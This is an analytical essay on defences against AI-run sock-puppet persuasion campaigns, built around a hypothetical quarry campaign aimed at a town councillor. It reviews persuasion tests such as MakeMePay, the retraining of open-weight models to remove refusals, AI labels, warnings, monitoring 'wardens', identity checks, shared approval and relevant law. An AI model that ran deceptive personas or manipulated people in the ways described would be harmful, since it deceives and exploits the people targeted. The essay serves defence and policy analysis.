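Schroeder and colleagues also want AI companies to submit their models to standardized persuasion tests. OpenAI has run its own tests, such as MakeMePay, in which one AI model tries to talk another into handing over money. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), which used a similar scenario with people, suggests that tests between AI models may overestimate how easily people give in. This fits the evidence that simulated targets change their minds differently from real ones.

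A persuasion test protects people only if the company acts on the result, and it's unclear what the company should do, because the same ability to persuade is useful to a teacher or a doctor. A more useful test might measure whether a model will run six deceptive personas against a named person for several weeks, and how quickly the company's monitoring detects the campaign. No AI company appears to have published such a test.

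### The gap left by open-weight models

These safeguards work only if the operator uses a model that the company controls. Once somebody downloads an open-weight model, the developer can't see what it writes, close the user's account or recall the copy. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but a skilled user can retrain it to comply. Adler and colleagues list open-weight releases among the reasons that large-scale deception is becoming harder to prevent.

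American officials told The New York Times that operators already use such models. The gap matters even more for a small campaign, because writing two hundred short posts takes very little computing power and doesn't require the best model.

Restricting open-weight models would therefore do little to prevent the quarry campaign, though it might prevent one operator from running hundreds of similar campaigns at once. It would also take the models away from researchers, small companies and people who want to keep their data on their own machines. Defenders have to stop a small campaign mainly at the steps the model can't complete alone, which are getting accounts past the platform, reaching the target and being believed.

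### Labels on AI text

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people resist an argument more when they know AI wrote it. Each of 1,601 Americans answered questions about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and then read a message supporting it by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label.

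The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label (0.11 points, 95 per cent confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), although 94.6 per cent of the people who saw it believed it. Even at the far end of that interval, the label removed less than a fifth of the effect. Labels also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they wanted to share it. Older participants, however, responded less to the AI label than to the human one.

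Gallegos and colleagues chose policies on which few people have firm views, and used messages full of facts and evidence. They suggest that such arguments may persuade people regardless of who makes them, and that a label might weaken a personal or emotional message more. The label also described the AI as an expert, which may have made people trust it more.

Sock puppets rely on who seems to be speaking as well as on the argument. If the retired teacher's comment about the school roof carried an AI label, the councillor might still find the point convincing, but she would have reason to wonder whether the teacher existed. The experiment didn't test this, because none of its messages came from an invented neighbour. The main difficulty is getting the comment labelled. A hidden operator won't label it, detectors of AI text are unreliable, and many honest residents would get the same label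 for using AI to fix their spelling. Labels also tend to affect people's beliefs about a post more than their behaviour. Wei and colleagues cite research in which labels on synthetic social media content made people more aware of AI but hardly changed their engagement.

### Warnings given beforehand

Warning people in advance may help, because people who recognize a persuasive tactic tend to reinterpret the attempt and may start to argue back. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports one experiment with 1,992 people in which a general warning reduced an AI model's persuasive effect by 1.81 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.74 to 2.89). The outcome combined people's stated attitudes with a decision about donating real money.

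In another comparison, a general warning reduced attitude change by 3.23 points and a specific one by 3.50. Both results were close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the difference between them is too small to be meaningful. This conflicts with the research on fake comments, where only a warning that rebutted the actual arguments worked. This may be because a warning about AI is easier to apply when people can easily tell that an AI is persuading them, whereas the councillor would first have to suspect that the retired teacher was an AI.

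*Train Yourself as an LLM* used a longer exercise, in which participants spent about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training, and AI then persuaded them less across the situations tested. The exercise improved their knowledge of AI, but people who knew more were not harder to persuade, so it's unclear why it worked. Participants also viewed the AI's ethical recommendations more favourably, so they were not simply rejecting everything it suggested. That is encouraging, because a warning that made the councillor distrust every new correspondent would harm the real residents who write to her.

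Software could give such warnings during a conversation. *LLM Wardens* (2026) proposes a second AI that watches for manipulation and belongs to neither side, and notes that few countermeasures against AI persuasion have been proposed. The six quarry accounts would be hard for a warden to detect, because each message is polite and harmless when read alone. To detect the pattern, the warden would need access to the councillor's email, comments and group chats, and to the private messages of everybody who writes to her.

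### Checking people and asking an outsider

The simplest way to check a persona is to contact the supposed person through a channel that the persona did not supply. Replying to the same address only tests whether the operator answers. If the persona uses a real person's name, as TA453's often did, the target can call that person's employer on a number from the employer's website. No experiment appears to have measured how often such checks expose sock puppets, but they challenge the belief that the accounts are different people, which the campaign needs most.

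The target doesn't have to check everybody. Suppose that 15 of the councillor's 40 new correspondents have mentioned the quarry, including all six sock puppets. If she checks three of the 15 at random, the chance that at least one is fake is:

1 − (9/15 × 8/14 × 7/13) ≈ 82 per cent

Checking three of all 40 at random would give her only a 39 per cent chance. Both figures assume that a check always exposes a fake, which is more realistic in a small town than on an international software project. Each check takes a few minutes and might offend a real resident. She can reduce the offence by asking everyone the same thing, for example by inviting all 15 to a meeting at the town hall. A persona can't attend, but some real people won't come, so absence alone doesn't prove that someone is fake.

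Targets can also talk to someone outside the conversation, who has not spent weeks reading the six accounts and may disagree with them. In Asch's experiments, a single dissenter greatly reduced conformity. A colleague can notice that six strangers have taken up the same subject. This advice is hardest to follow for the people who need it most, because scammers tell victims to keep the investment secret and lonely people may have nobody to ask. The outsider should be someone the target knew before the campaign began, because a friend made in an investment chat may be another of the operator's accounts.

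### Decisions that need more than one person

Shared control attacks the last step. If a payment or a software release needs two people's approval, an operator has to win over both. Suppose that the campaign has a 10 per cent chance with each of them:

chance of success = 0.10 × 0.10 = 1 per cent

This is the best case, because it assumes the two people decide independently. If the second just trusts the first, the chance stays at 10 per cent. A rule that every release needs a second maintainer's approval might have stopped the attack on axios, where the attacker needed control of only one man's computer. But the campaign against XZ Utils pushed the maintainer to share control, and the person he shared it with was the attacker. The second approver therefore has to be someone whose identity and interests the first can check.

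Shared control also makes an action easier to block, even as it makes it harder to obtain. An operator who wants to stop a decision needs to persuade only one of the people who must approve it. Majority votes give little protection when they are close. In the quarry case, the whole council votes, but the other members are evenly split, so the target's vote decides the outcome. Requiring a larger majority for irreversible decisions would help, but it would also let a minority obstruct honest ones. A less disruptive measure is a delay between the first vote and the final one, which gives opponents time to examine new arguments and lets some of the effect of persuasion fade.

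### The proposals for AI swarms

Schroeder and colleagues aim to make manipulation more expensive and more likely to be discovered, though they don't expect to prevent every campaign. The table compares their main proposals with existing measures.

| Proposal | State in December 2026 | Likely value to one target |
|---|---|---|
| Constant monitoring for coordinated accounts, with public audits | Platforms look for networks and publish some removals, apparently without public audits of their detectors | Low, since six accounts leave little data |
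| "AI shields" that let users see or hide posts from likely swarms | No large platform appears to offer one | Moderate, if they work across services |
| An international network of researchers that collects and verifies incidents | Companies and research groups publish separate reports | Low, unless it accepts reports from individuals |
| Cutting the income from fake engagement | Partial rules against selling it | Low, since the operator wants a vote and not advertising money |
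| Standard persuasion tests for AI models | Companies run their own | Low |
| Stronger proof of identity | Limited use by Reddit, Zoom and others | Moderate |

For monitoring, they propose detectors that scan live traffic for unlikely patterns, so that nobody has to judge whether posts are true. They doubt that platforms will do this voluntarily, because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. Governments could instead have app stores and advertising markets remove platforms that refuse. They warn that officials could use such powers to punish platforms selectively, and that swarms could turn the shields against real people by reporting those people as fake.

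The proposed research network, an AI Influence Observatory, would publish verified reports that regulators could act on. The United States has moved the other way. Lesser (2025) writes that over the previous year it had dismantled the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, closed the State Department's Global Engagement Center, and effectively dismantled a third office under the Director of National Intelligence. Those offices dealt with foreign governments, so they would not have investigated a quarry company, but a dissident facing a foreign police force now has fewer places to seek help.

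Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms cut the income from manipulation by paying nothing for content that swarms have spread, discounting fake engagement when ranking posts, and publishing audited figures on bot traffic. A 2024 US Federal Trade Commission rule already bans trade in fake followers and views in some commercial cases. If such measures raised the price of accounts tenfold, they could put a seller of bulk engagement out of business, but the quarry operator's six accounts would still cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

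### What the law covers

According to Stanford HAI, the European Union's AI Act requires those who deploy AI-generated or manipulated content to label it, with some exceptions for text. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to society, including deliberate manipulation through fake accounts. In the United Kingdom, the Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to tackle illegal content, including foreign interference. It also makes it an offence to send a message that the sender knows is false, intending to cause non-trivial psychological or physical harm. In the United States, two labelling bills introduced in Congress in 2023 did not pass, and prosecutors rely mainly on general laws against fraud, threats and harassment.

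These laws fit some aims much better than others. Investment scams are fraud and death threats are crimes, no matter who writes the messages or whether the sender is real. But a domestic company that uses six polite fake accounts to praise a quarry might break every platform's rules without clearly committing any of these offences, though local rules on lobbying or planning could still apply. Even when an offence is clear, someone has to identify the operator and bring them to court. The Chinese officers charged in 2023 remain out of reach of the court that charged them.
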